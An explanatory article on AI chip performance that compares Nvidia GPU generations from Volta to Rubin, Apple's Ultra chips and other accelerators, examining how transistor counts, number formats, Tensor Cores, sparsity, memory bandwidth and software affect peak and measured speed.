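Nvidia sped up low-precision multiplication and exponentials, the kinds of arithmetic that matter most for running AI models. Exponentials are part of attention, the step in which a language model calculates how strongly each token should depend on the others. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sacrificed INT8 and FP64 performance, which many AI models don't need, to speed up low-precision NVFP4 arithmetic.

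A higher clock rate can't explain the gain in NVFP4, because it would have raised the FP8 peak too. Extra transistors hidden by rounding can't explain it either, because two counts that both round to 208 billion can differ by at most a billion, which is only 0.5% of the total.

Between Hopper and Blackwell, the number of exponentials computed per second rose by 11%, from 4.5 to 5 trillion, while the transistor count rose by 160%. The rate then more than doubled in Blackwell Ultra with no increase in transistors.

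Some published figures hide or exaggerate these differences. Nvidia's sparse NVFP4 rate is 20 petaFLOP/s for both GPUs, so comparing only sparse figures would show no improvement. Tom's Hardware lists FP8 as rising from 4.5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, but that compares a dense rate with a sparse one.

How much faster or slower a program runs on Blackwell Ultra than on Blackwell depends on how it spends its time. Suppose an AI model on Blackwell spends 50% of its time on NVFP4 multiplication, 20% on exponentials and 30% waiting for memory, with no overlap. On Blackwell Ultra it takes 0.5 ÷ 1.5 + 0.2 ÷ 2.14 + 0.3, or 73% as long, so it runs 1.4 times as fast. A simulation that spends 10% of its time on Blackwell on FP64 arithmetic and 90% waiting for memory, again with no overlap, takes 0.1 × 28.8 + 0.9, or 3.8 times as long, on Blackwell Ultra.

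Memory capacity and power also differ between the two GPUs. NVFP4 stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs 225 gigabytes, which fits on one Blackwell Ultra but would have to be split between two Blackwells. The transistor count doesn't reflect this difference because the extra memory is in the HBM chips.

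A data centre with 8.4 megawatts for its GPUs can run 7,000 Blackwells or 6,000 Blackwell Ultras at maximum power. The Ultras would have 29% more total NVFP4 capacity but 14% less total FP8 capacity.

### Apple's Ultra chips and Nvidia's GPUs

Performance can differ even more between chips that different companies design for different purposes. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop chip, has 184 billion transistors, only 12% fewer than Nvidia's Blackwell. Its predecessor, the M2 Ultra, has 134 billion (Apple, 2023), two thirds more than Nvidia's H100.

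| | M2 Ultra | H100 | M3 Ultra | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, billions | 134 | 80 | 184 | 208 |
| FP32 vector peak, teraFLOP/s | 27 | 67 | about 29 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 0.80 | 3.35 | 0.82 | 8 |
| Maximum memory, GB | 192 | 80 | 512 | 192 |

*Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) reports the M2 Ultra's speed. The M3 Ultra's speed is an estimate that assumes each of its 80 GPU cores is as fast as each of the M2 Ultra's 76.

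The M2 Ultra and the H100 are a more striking pair because the H100 has fewer transistors but is 2.5 times as fast in FP32 and has four times the bandwidth. Their manufacturing processes are also closely related. The computer scientist Tao Schardl gives the general reason in MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, saying that hardware built for one field can use "far fewer transistors" and run its programs tens to hundreds of times faster.

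The gap is much wider in matrix multiplication, for which Nvidia's GPUs have Tensor Cores. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) measured 14 to 15 teraFLOP/s in FP16 on Apple's M4 Max, which has up to 40 GPU cores of a newer generation than the M3 Ultra's. Twice that, about 30 teraFLOP/s, is a reasonable estimate for the M3 Ultra. Blackwell's peak in a 16-bit format is 2,250 teraFLOP/s, about 75 times that estimate.

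That ratio is somewhat unfair to Apple because it compares a measured rate with a theoretical peak. But the gap is also large when both rates are measured. In the same test, Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card reached 119 teraFLOP/s, eight times the M4 Max's rate.

Apple used the M3 Ultra's transistors for a whole computer. HotHardware's *Apple Unveils M3 Ultra* lists up to 32 CPU cores and a 32-core "Neural Engine" for AI tasks, as well as the GPU. Blackwell needs a separate CPU to run an operating system. The M3 Ultra is therefore far more useful to someone compiling software or editing a video.

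Blackwell is faster partly because it uses more power. A Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra draws at most 270 watts, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026), while Blackwell alone can use 1,200. Blackwell does 75 times as much 16-bit matrix arithmetic as the M3 Ultra, but only about 17 times as much per watt. In FP32 vector arithmetic, the M3 Ultra does about 60% more per watt.

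The Mac also has far more memory than most GPUs. In a test of language models for paper search, two of the models were too large for a pair of Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes each, but both fit on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes. For those models, the Mac's larger memory mattered more than its slower arithmetic.

### Changing only the software

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, describes an experiment at MIT with a program that multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Changing only the program made it about 60,000 times as fast on the same machine.

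*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson 2018) gives the running times for an earlier version of the experiment. The computer had two nine-core Intel Xeon chips and a peak of 836 billion operations per second. Intel's Raja Koduri included the speedups from the 2020 article in a talk (Koduri 2020).

| Program | Time in 2018, seconds | Total speedup in 2018 | Total speedup in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
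| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 47 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 118 | – |
| Compiler optimisation | 54.6 | 385 | – |
| All cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 366 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 6,727 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 62,806 |

Python was slow because it is an interpreted language. While the program runs, another program called an interpreter decodes each statement and carries it out, which happens billions of times in a large matrix multiplication. A C compiler translates the whole program beforehand. Java is in between because it translates frequently used parts while the program runs.

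Changing the order of the loops made the program 6.5 times as fast without changing the result. The computer stores each matrix row by row, but the first C program read one matrix down its columns, so each number it needed was 4,096 places after the previous one. The processor fetches memory in blocks of eight numbers, and the new order used all eight, whereas the first program used only one before moving on to another block.

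Dividing the matrices into blocks reduced memory traffic further. The simple program needs about 16.8 million memory accesses to calculate one row of the result, which has 4,096 numbers. Calculating a 64-by-64 block, which also has 4,096 numbers, takes only about 528,000 accesses because the program uses each number it reads many times. The smaller set of data also fits in the cache.

The remaining gains came from hardware that the earlier programs had left idle. Using all 18 cores made the program almost 18 times as fast. Vector instructions then let each core work on several numbers at once. The size of each gain depends on which changes came before it. In the 2020 version, using all the cores brought a gain of only eight times, and dividing the matrices brought a gain of 18 times.

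A transistor count that doubles every two years takes 32 years to grow 60,000-fold. But the comparison with Python greatly exaggerates what better software can usually achieve. The Python program, which MIT (2024) prints in its course slides, multiplies large matrices using three nested loops over ordinary lists. A Python programmer would normally call NumPy instead, a library that passes the work to fast compiled code.

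PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) tested this difference with 1,500-by-1,500 matrices on an old two-core laptop. Python loops took 513 seconds, about 3,000 times as long as NumPy's 0.17 seconds. According to the post, Python is "completely unsuited for" this problem.

A better starting point makes the gain much smaller. In Leiserson's 2018 figures, the final program is about 2,900 times as fast as the first C program, but about 140 times as fast as C with the loops reordered and the compiler's optimisation switched on. Most of the latter gain comes from using 18 cores instead of one. Intel's mathematics library took 0.41 seconds, so someone already using it would have gained almost nothing. Leiserson warned his students that they wouldn't generally see improvements as large as the one for matrix multiplication.

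Much ordinary software is still far slower than it could be. According to MIT CSAIL, programmers save time by adapting existing programs to new problems instead of writing new ones. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as a purpose-built program, software with twenty layers of them runs at about 1% of the possible speed. Well-known benchmark programs can also have room for large gains, as when compiler improvements made Libquantum 18 times as fast.

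Hardware limits how much software improvements can increase speed. The final program reached 42% of the machine's peak, so perfect code for the same method could have been at most 2.4 times as fast. Any further gain would have required a faster machine or a method that needs fewer operations.

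## Statistics on successive AI chips

From Volta in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, the transistor count of Nvidia's largest GPU rose 16-fold. Peak speed rose 4-fold in FP64 vector arithmetic, 32-fold in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 280-fold when each chip uses its fastest number format. The count was a fair guide to some peak rates and a very poor guide to others.

The table gives dense peak rates in teraFLOP/s for the main data-centre product of each generation.

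| | Volta (2017) | Ampere (2020) | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Rubin ÷ Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, billions | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 336 | 16 |
| FP64 vector | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | 40 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 16-bit matrix | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 32 |
| 8-bit | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 282 |
| 4-bit matrix | – | 1,248 | – | 10,000 | 35,000 | – |
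| Fastest format | 125 | 1,248 | 1,979 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 280 |

The figures for Volta and Ampere come from Nvidia's launch specifications (Nvidia 2017, 2020). Volta's Tensor Cores accepted only 16-bit inputs, so 8-bit arithmetic ran on its general-purpose units and was slower. The 8-bit figures for Volta and Ampere and the 4-bit figure for Ampere are for integers, while those for later chips are for floating-point numbers.

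At Hopper's launch, Nvidia (2022) gave preliminary figures of 30 teraFLOP/s for FP64 and 1,000 for FP16. The finished chip reaches 34 and 989, respectively. Glenn Lockwood's reference notes on supercomputer hardware list the final matrix rates.

Nvidia gives Blackwell's rates for a module of two GPUs, and most of them are sparse. One GPU's dense rate is a quarter of the module's sparse rate, so 10 petaFLOP/s in FP16 becomes 2.5. Lockwood also lists a 1,000-watt version of Blackwell that reaches 2.25 petaFLOP/s, the figure used in the comparison with Apple's chips. Nvidia lists Rubin's dense rates directly.

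### Operations per transistor

Dividing each rate by the transistor count gives the number of operations per second for each transistor.

| | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector | 370 | 179 | 425 | 192 | 98 |
| 16-bit matrix | 5,900 | 5,800 | 12,400 | 12,000 | 11,900 |
| 8-bit | 2,900 | 11,500 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 52,100 |
| 4-bit matrix | – | 23,000 | – | 48,100 | 104,200 |

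In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, performance per transistor has changed by less than 4% since Hopper, as theory predicts for chips that mainly multiply matrices when the number format stays the same. Multiplying Hopper's 2022 speed by the ratio of Rubin's transistor count to Hopper's would have predicted Rubin's 16-bit speed almost exactly, but the same method would have failed for the other formats.

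| | Prediction from Hopper, teraFLOP/s | Rubin's actual peak, teraFLOP/s | Prediction ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector | 143 | 33 | 4.3 |
| 16-bit matrix | 4,150 | 4,000 | 1.04 |
| 8-bit matrix | 8,310 | 17,500 | 0.47 |

Even the 16-bit rate hasn't always followed the transistor count. Scaling Ampere's rate by the count would have given 460 teraFLOP/s for Hopper, less than half the actual figure. According to Nvidia's specifications, a complete Ampere die has 128 streaming multiprocessors and a complete Hopper die has 144, so the number of transistors per multiprocessor, including its share of the rest of the chip, rose by 31%. Hopper was faster than this scaling suggests because each multiprocessor does twice as much matrix arithmetic per cycle and the clock is about 1.3 times as fast.

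Nvidia also enables a larger share of the Hopper die. The A100, the main Ampere product, uses 108 of its 128 multiprocessors (84%), and the H100 uses 132 of 144 (92%). The transistor counts include the unused multiprocessors. Together these changes multiply performance per transistor by 2 ÷ 1.31 × 1.3 × 1.09, or about 2.2, which matches the rise in the table.

FP64 performance per transistor shows no steady trend. It halved from Volta to Ampere, more than doubled in Hopper and then halved twice. Earlier generations varied even more, because Nvidia changed how many FP64 units it put on a chip.

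| | Kepler (K40) | Maxwell (M40) | Pascal (P100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, billions | 7.1 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| FP64 units | 960 | 96 | 1,792 |
| FP64 peak, teraFLOP/s | 1.68 | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| FP32 peak, teraFLOP/s | 5.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Maxwell had 13% more transistors than Kepler but an eighth of its FP64 speed. Pascal had about twice as many transistors as Maxwell and was 25 times as fast in FP64. FP32 speed rose both times.

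Nvidia has also reduced its dedicated hardware for FP64 matrix multiplication. Hopper reaches 67 teraFLOP/s on this task, while Blackwell reaches only 40 despite having 2.6 times as many transistors. Nvidia rates Blackwell at 150 teraFLOP/s, nearly four times as high, when software does the same task by combining several low-precision passes.

### How Tensor Cores get more work from each transistor

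An ordinary arithmetic unit carries out one multiply-add at a time, which counts as two operations. For each multiply-add, the chip has to fetch and decode an instruction, read three numbers from registers and write back a result. The transistors that do this take up space and use power but do no arithmetic.

A Tensor Core spreads that overhead over many operations. In Volta, each one takes three 4 × 4 blocks of numbers, A, B and C, and calculates A × B + C. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-adds, and the core finishes all 64 in one cycle. Ordinary units would have to read 192 numbers for the same work, three for each multiply-add. The Tensor Core reads only the 48 numbers in the three blocks, because each number in A and B contributes to four results.

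Volta's main product, the V100, has 640 Tensor Cores and runs at 1.53 GHz. Its peak is therefore:

**640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion operations per second**

The same chip has 5,120 ordinary FP32 units, which reach 15.7 teraFLOP/s at the same clock rate. The Tensor Cores are eight times as fast, and Nvidia described the additional area and power they require as "modest".

With this design, Volta was almost six times as fast as Pascal in 16-bit arithmetic, with 38% more transistors. Nvidia advertised a 12-fold gain for training AI models, but that figure compared Volta's Tensor Cores with Pascal's FP32 units. Pascal was twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so a factor of two in the advertised gain came from the shorter format.

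Later generations made the Tensor Cores larger. A multiprocessor does 512 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle on Volta, 1,024 on Ampere, 2,048 on Hopper and 4,096 on Blackwell. Ampere also added FP64 to the Tensor Cores. One FP64 matrix instruction on Ampere replaces eight ordinary multiply-add instructions on Volta, which Nvidia says reduces instruction fetches, scheduling and register reads. As a result, the A100 does 19.5 teraFLOP/s of FP64 matrix arithmetic, twice its vector rate.

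These gains apply only to matrix multiplication. A program that adds two long lists of numbers has no blocks to reuse, so it runs on the ordinary units at the vector rate.

### Shorter number formats

Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small product for every pair of digits, and a hardware multiplier works in much the same way. An FP16 number has 11 significant binary digits, so a multiplier combines 121 pairs. Hopper introduced two kinds of FP8. The more precise one has 4 significant digits, so it needs only 16 pairs, and the other has fewer digits but covers a wider range of values.

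An FP8 multiplier can therefore be much smaller than an FP16 one, but Hopper is only twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16. Multipliers are only part of a Tensor Core. Hopper still adds up the products in FP16 or FP32, because small errors would otherwise accumulate over thousands of additions. The registers and wires that feed the multipliers also deliver a limited number of bits per cycle, so halving the length of each number only doubles how many numbers they can deliver.

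Blackwell also doubles its arithmetic rate each time the number of bits is halved. Tirumala and Wong list 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle for each multiprocessor in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. Blackwell also supports a 6-bit format, FP6, but runs it at the FP8 rate, so FP6 uses less memory than FP8 but is no faster.

Rubin departs from this pattern, with an FP8 rate 4.4 times its FP16 rate instead of twice. From Blackwell to Rubin, FP16 speed rose 1.6-fold, in line with the transistor count, while FP8 and NVFP4 speeds rose 3.5-fold. Analysts at SemiAnalysis report the same ratios and see them as a sign that Nvidia is concentrating on FP8 and FP4. Nvidia probably devoted a larger share of the new transistors to those formats.

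Speed in 8-bit whole-number arithmetic (INT8) fell about 20-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, while 8-bit floating-point speed rose 3.5-fold. Lockwood lists about 5,000 trillion INT8 operations per second for Blackwell and 250 trillion for Rubin. Nvidia had already made most of that cut in Blackwell Ultra.

The gains from short formats are useful only if AI models still work well with less precise numbers. Blackwell's scaling factors help in FP4 by adjusting the range of values to suit each short group of numbers. Tirumala and Wong, who work at Nvidia, compared FP4 with a 16-bit format on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 in both formats, and one with 15 billion parameters scored 64.2 in the 16-bit format and 64.5 in FP4.

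This is good evidence that those two models could answer questions in FP4. Training needs more precision because it makes many small adjustments to the parameters. Even at FP8, Nvidia's software for Hopper selects 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic for each layer of a model. A chip's rate in its fastest format is therefore an upper limit on how quickly it could run a whole model, and few models use that format throughout.

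### Rubin's 50-petaFLOP/s rating

Nvidia often advertises Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 rather than the 35 used here. In its specifications, Nvidia labels the higher figure "inference" (running a finished model) and the lower one "training". According to the footnotes, the 50 is sparse and the 35 is dense, so inference doesn't automatically run at the higher rate.

Nvidia first offered sparse arithmetic in Ampere. The method works on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers train the model normally, set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and then train it a little more to recover its accuracy. The Tensor Cores skip the zeros and finish in half the time, which raises the A100's FP16 rating from 312 to 624 teraFLOP/s.

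Nvidia reported almost no loss of accuracy on dozens of models, but developers have to prepare each model this way, and a model with ordinary dense weights runs no faster.

Rubin's higher rating relies on what Nvidia calls "adaptive compression", which the hardware performs. This compression raises the rate by 43%, whereas Ampere's method doubled it.

Comparing one chip's dense figure with another's sparse figure can greatly change the apparent progress. In NVFP4, Blackwell does 10 petaFLOP/s dense and 20 sparse, while Rubin does 35 dense and 50 sparse. Rubin is therefore 3.5 times as fast by the dense figures and 2.5 times as fast by the sparse ones. Nvidia's own comparison for inference uses Rubin's sparse figure and Blackwell's dense one, which suggests a fivefold gain.

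### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

In his slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimated how much each kind of improvement had contributed to the speed of the company's GPUs. The slides start with the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, and end with the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion.

| Source of improvement | Gain |
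|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (from FP32 to 8-bit) | about 16 × |
| Instructions that do more work, including those for Tensor Cores | about 12.5 × |
| Manufacturing process (from 28 nm to 5 nm) | about 2.5 × |
| Sparsity | 2 × |
| Total | about 1,000 × |

By this account, better manufacturing made the chips only 2.5 times as fast, and the rest of the speedup came from design. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, contrasts this with an earlier time, when engineers could rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster.

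The thousandfold figure compares the K20X's rate for 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) with the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers. The H100's rate is also for sparse computation. Dally's slides for DARPA, the US defence research agency, give 4 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 2 without it. Using the lower rate, the gain is about 500-fold.

Dally's factor of 2.5 is also much smaller than the growth in transistor count. The K40, a close relative of the K20X, had 7.1 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Both numbers can be right because Nvidia needed extra transistors to build large Tensor Cores, but Dally credits the resulting speed to the instructions that use them. The 500-fold gain can also be split into 11 times as many transistors and 45 times as many operations per transistor. On a logarithmic scale, the transistor count then accounts for about 39% of the gain,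 compared with 15% for manufacturing in Dally's breakdown.

Nvidia designs its GPUs and pays TSMC to make them, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising design. But its published specifications support the main point that, even after allowing for 11 times as many transistors, most of the improvement came from getting more operations out of each one.

### Trends across many makers

Nvidia's chips might be unusual, so a wider sample is useful. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators from many companies. It includes chips used to train notable models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning and others clearly designed for machine learning. It excludes CPUs. The performance figures come mainly from makers' datasheets, so they are peak rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* was last updated on 19 November 2026.

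Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and reports a similar trend for 32-bit performance. This is slightly slower than Moore's law and gives a 22-fold increase over a decade, compared with 32-fold for Moore's law. Tensor Cores and shorter number formats brought gains on top of the 36%.

Nvidia's 16-bit matrix rate has grown faster, by 47% a year from Volta to Rubin. Epoch's published trend covers chips up to October 2025, so it doesn't include Rubin. These trends are for single chips, and the industry's total computing capacity grows much faster because companies buy more chips each year.

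Epoch's data sometimes mixes different kinds of rate. Its series for FP16 without Tensor Cores lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOP/s, the speed of its general units, but lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at 2,200 teraFLOP/s, its Tensor Core rate. That makes the B200 look 17 times as fast, but in the Tensor Core series, which compares the two chips fairly, it is 2.2 times as fast. Entries like the B200's would make the 16-bit trend look steeper than it is.

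Chips from the same year also differ widely. These four all date from 2024.

| | FP32, teraFLOP/s | 16-bit matrix, teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA v2 | 2.8 | 180 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 14 | 1,700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 67 | 990 |
| AMD MI325X | 160 | 1,300 |

AMD's chip is 11 times as fast as Intel's in FP32 but about a quarter slower in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. A trend line therefore shows how the field has progressed but gives little information about any one chip.

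Epoch attributes the growth to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Prather links speed more closely to the transistor count, concluding that GPUs turned their extra transistors fully into speed. This conclusion is based on a trend fitted to the FP64 speed of GPUs from 2006 to 2023, excluding Tensor Cores, which shows growth of 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

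The trend ended soon afterwards. At 40% a year, FP64 speed would have risen from Hopper's 34 teraFLOP/s in 2022 to about 130 in 2026, but Rubin reaches only 33. The transistor count continued to grow, but Nvidia no longer used the new transistors for FP64, so the count stopped being a guide to FP64 speed after seventeen years of close agreement.

### The accelerator wall

The best evidence that transistors drive performance comes from accelerators whose designs have matured. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They compared the improvement between two chips with the improvement that the transistors alone should have brought:

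**specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the transistors**

The expected gain comes from a model based on the datasheets of thousands of chips. If a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one, and its transistors should have made it 8 times as fast, the return is 1.5. A return of 1 means the new design gets no more from its transistors than the old one did.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed most of the gains in mature fields, such as Bitcoin mining, to better transistors. Mining chips calculate one fixed function, SHA-256, as many times per second as possible. According to an account of the research published by SIGARCH, the chips changed little after a few one-time design improvements, so further speed had to come mostly from the transistors. Graphics chips also relied on extra transistors.

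Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the number of transistors on a chip to stop growing. Designers would then have less and less room for improvement, until they reached an "accelerator wall."

This supports the use of transistor count only indirectly, because "better transistors" can mean faster or more efficient ones as well as more of them, and the count measures only their number. The count can still serve as a rough substitute for the expected gain when the same idea is applied to Nvidia's GPUs.

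| | Gain in performance | Gain in transistors | Performance gain ÷ transistor gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta in FP16 to Rubin in NVFP4 | 280 × | 15.9 × | 17.6 |
| Volta to Rubin, both in 16-bit | 32 × | 15.9 × | 2.0 |
| Hopper to Rubin, both in 16-bit | 4.0 × | 4.2 × | 0.96 |
| Hopper to Rubin, both in FP8 | 8.8 × | 4.2 × | 2.1 |

The table helps to reconcile Fuchs and Wentzlaff with Dally. His comparison starts with a GPU that had no circuits designed for AI, so large one-time gains were still available. It also allows later chips to use shorter numbers, which a Bitcoin miner can't do because SHA-256 requires an exact result. Once Tensor Cores were well established and the format stayed at 16 bits, Nvidia's chips improved much like the mature accelerators, and nearly all the further gain came with additional transistors.

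Nvidia doubled FP8 performance per transistor between Hopper and Rubin, which shows that better design is still bringing gains even when the numbers stay 8 bits long. Transistor counts are still growing too, although Nvidia had to put two large dies in one package to keep up the pace.

Shorter number formats, the largest factor in Dally's breakdown, can add less speed in the future than they have so far. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, as most earlier ones did, chips would become four times as fast, provided that AI models could still work with such imprecise numbers.

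## Measurements of AI chips running real workloads

In published measurements of large training runs, AI chips sustain less than half of their peak speed, and a chip generating text for a single user can run at less than 1% of its peak. The measured speedup from one generation of Nvidia's GPUs to the next has usually been between the growth in transistor count and the growth in peak speed. Software updates alone have sometimes sped up a chip as much as a new generation did.

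### The roofline model

A chip can't do arithmetic faster than its peak rate, and it can't do arithmetic on numbers that memory hasn't delivered yet. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, combines these two limits:

**attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity**

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

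Blackwell Ultra has a dense NVFP4 peak of 15 petaFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so a program needs to perform about 1,900 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach the peak.

Text generation for one user falls far short of that, because the GPU does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. The attainable speed is 8 trillion bytes per second × 4 operations per byte, or 32 teraFLOP/s, which is about 0.2% of the peak. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would add transistors without speeding up generation. This is also why the H20, which has slower arithmetic but faster memory than the H100, can generate text faster.

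A company that serves many users at once can do much better, because the GPU can read each weight once and use it to compute every user's next token.

| Users served together | Operations per byte | Attainable speed, petaFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 32 | 0.26 | 1.7% |
| 64 | 256 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 256 | 1,024 | 8.2 | 55% |
| 469 or more | 1,876 or more | 15 | 100% |

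These figures are optimistic because they leave out each user's context. While it generates text, a language model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and the GPU has to read them again for every new token. Users can't share this data. If the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes and each user's context takes up 2, only 44 users fit in Blackwell Ultra's 288 gigabytes of memory. To generate one token for each user, the GPU has to read all of that memory, which takes 36 milliseconds, and perform about 35 trillion operations. That works out to roughly 1 petaFLOP/s, or 6.5% of the peak.

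Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 256 tokens gives each expert an average of 8 tokens. The arithmetic intensity is about as low as for a batch of 8 tokens in an ordinary model.

A GPU processes thousands of tokens at once when it reads a prompt or trains a model, so it can do many operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 4-bit numbers and writing the result in 16 bits takes about 2,700 operations per byte, which is in principle enough to reach Blackwell Ultra's peak speed.

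### Arithmetic and bandwidth since Hopper

Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026 with a memory bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second, but its current specifications list 19.2. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, Nvidia lowered the figure in October and also cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. The lower figure for memory is consistent with vLLM (2026), a post by developers of software for running language models, which puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at about 2.4 times Blackwell's.

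The reduction slows text generation for one user by up to 13%, although Rubin's transistor count and peak FLOP/s stayed the same. The reduction was larger for a server with eight Rubin GPUs, where the total fell from 176 to 130 terabytes per second. That is about 16 terabytes per second per GPU, compared with 19.2 in the 72-GPU rack.

Rubin has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, so it must perform about 1,820 operations per byte to reach its dense NVFP4 peak. Text generation for one user can again use only about 0.2% of that peak.

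| | H100 (Hopper) | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest dense peak, petaFLOP/s | 2.0 (FP8) | 10 (NVFP4) | 15 (NVFP4) | 35 (NVFP4) |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Operations per byte needed for the peak | 590 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 1,820 |
| Users needed for the peak | 295 | 313 | 469 | 456 |
| Links to other GPUs, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

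From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, peak arithmetic rose 7.6-fold and bandwidth only 2.4-fold, so the operations per byte needed to keep the arithmetic units busy tripled. Much of this gap came from shorter number formats, which also reduce the bytes a program has to move, so the number of users needed to keep the units busy rose by only about 60%.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth stopped growing with Rubin, whose HBM4 memory has an interface twice as wide as the previous type's. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap narrowed from 295 operations per byte on the H100 to 208 on Rubin. Bandwidth depends largely on the HBM, whose transistors Nvidia doesn't count.

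### Links between chips

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and training them on one would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange results, which is much slower than reading from memory.

Within a rack, Rubin's NVLink connections carry 3 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions. The network between racks carries 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU. At its NVFP4 peak, Rubin could do about 1,800 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory, 12,000 in the time to exchange one byte within the rack, and 78,000 in the time to exchange one byte with another rack.

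Programmers try to hide this delay by sending one set of results while the GPU calculates the next. Suppose a training step needs 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 40 of communication. Without overlap, the step takes 120 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for a third of that time. With complete overlap, it takes 80. If a new chip does the arithmetic four times as fast but has the same links, the arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds but the communication still takes 40. The step therefore takes 40 milliseconds with complete overlap, and the program runs only twice as fast.

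Mixture-of-experts models place especially heavy demands on communication between GPUs, because each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs and then back. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, and every GPU waits for the slowest exchange to finish. Nvidia therefore balanced these delays in its 2026 training tests so that the communication would finish while the GPUs were still doing arithmetic.

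GPUs also wait when developers give each one a different set of the model's layers. The last GPU is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first GPU finishes its part early. With 8 GPUs and 32 batches in a simple schedule, each GPU is idle for 7 of every 39 time slots, or 18%. Splitting the same data into more batches reduces the idle time, but each batch then has fewer tokens and a lower arithmetic intensity.

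### Utilisation in large training runs

Researchers usually measure utilisation in training by counting the operations the model requires, excluding repeated or wasted work, and dividing that count by the time taken and the chip's peak rate.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 385 or 432 teraFLOP/s per GPU, depending on how operations in attention are counted. These rates are 39% and 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format with twice that peak, so the run reached about a fifth of the GPU's FP8 peak.

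An older run had similar utilisation at a larger scale. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% of the 16-bit peak on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Over 54 days the larger cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

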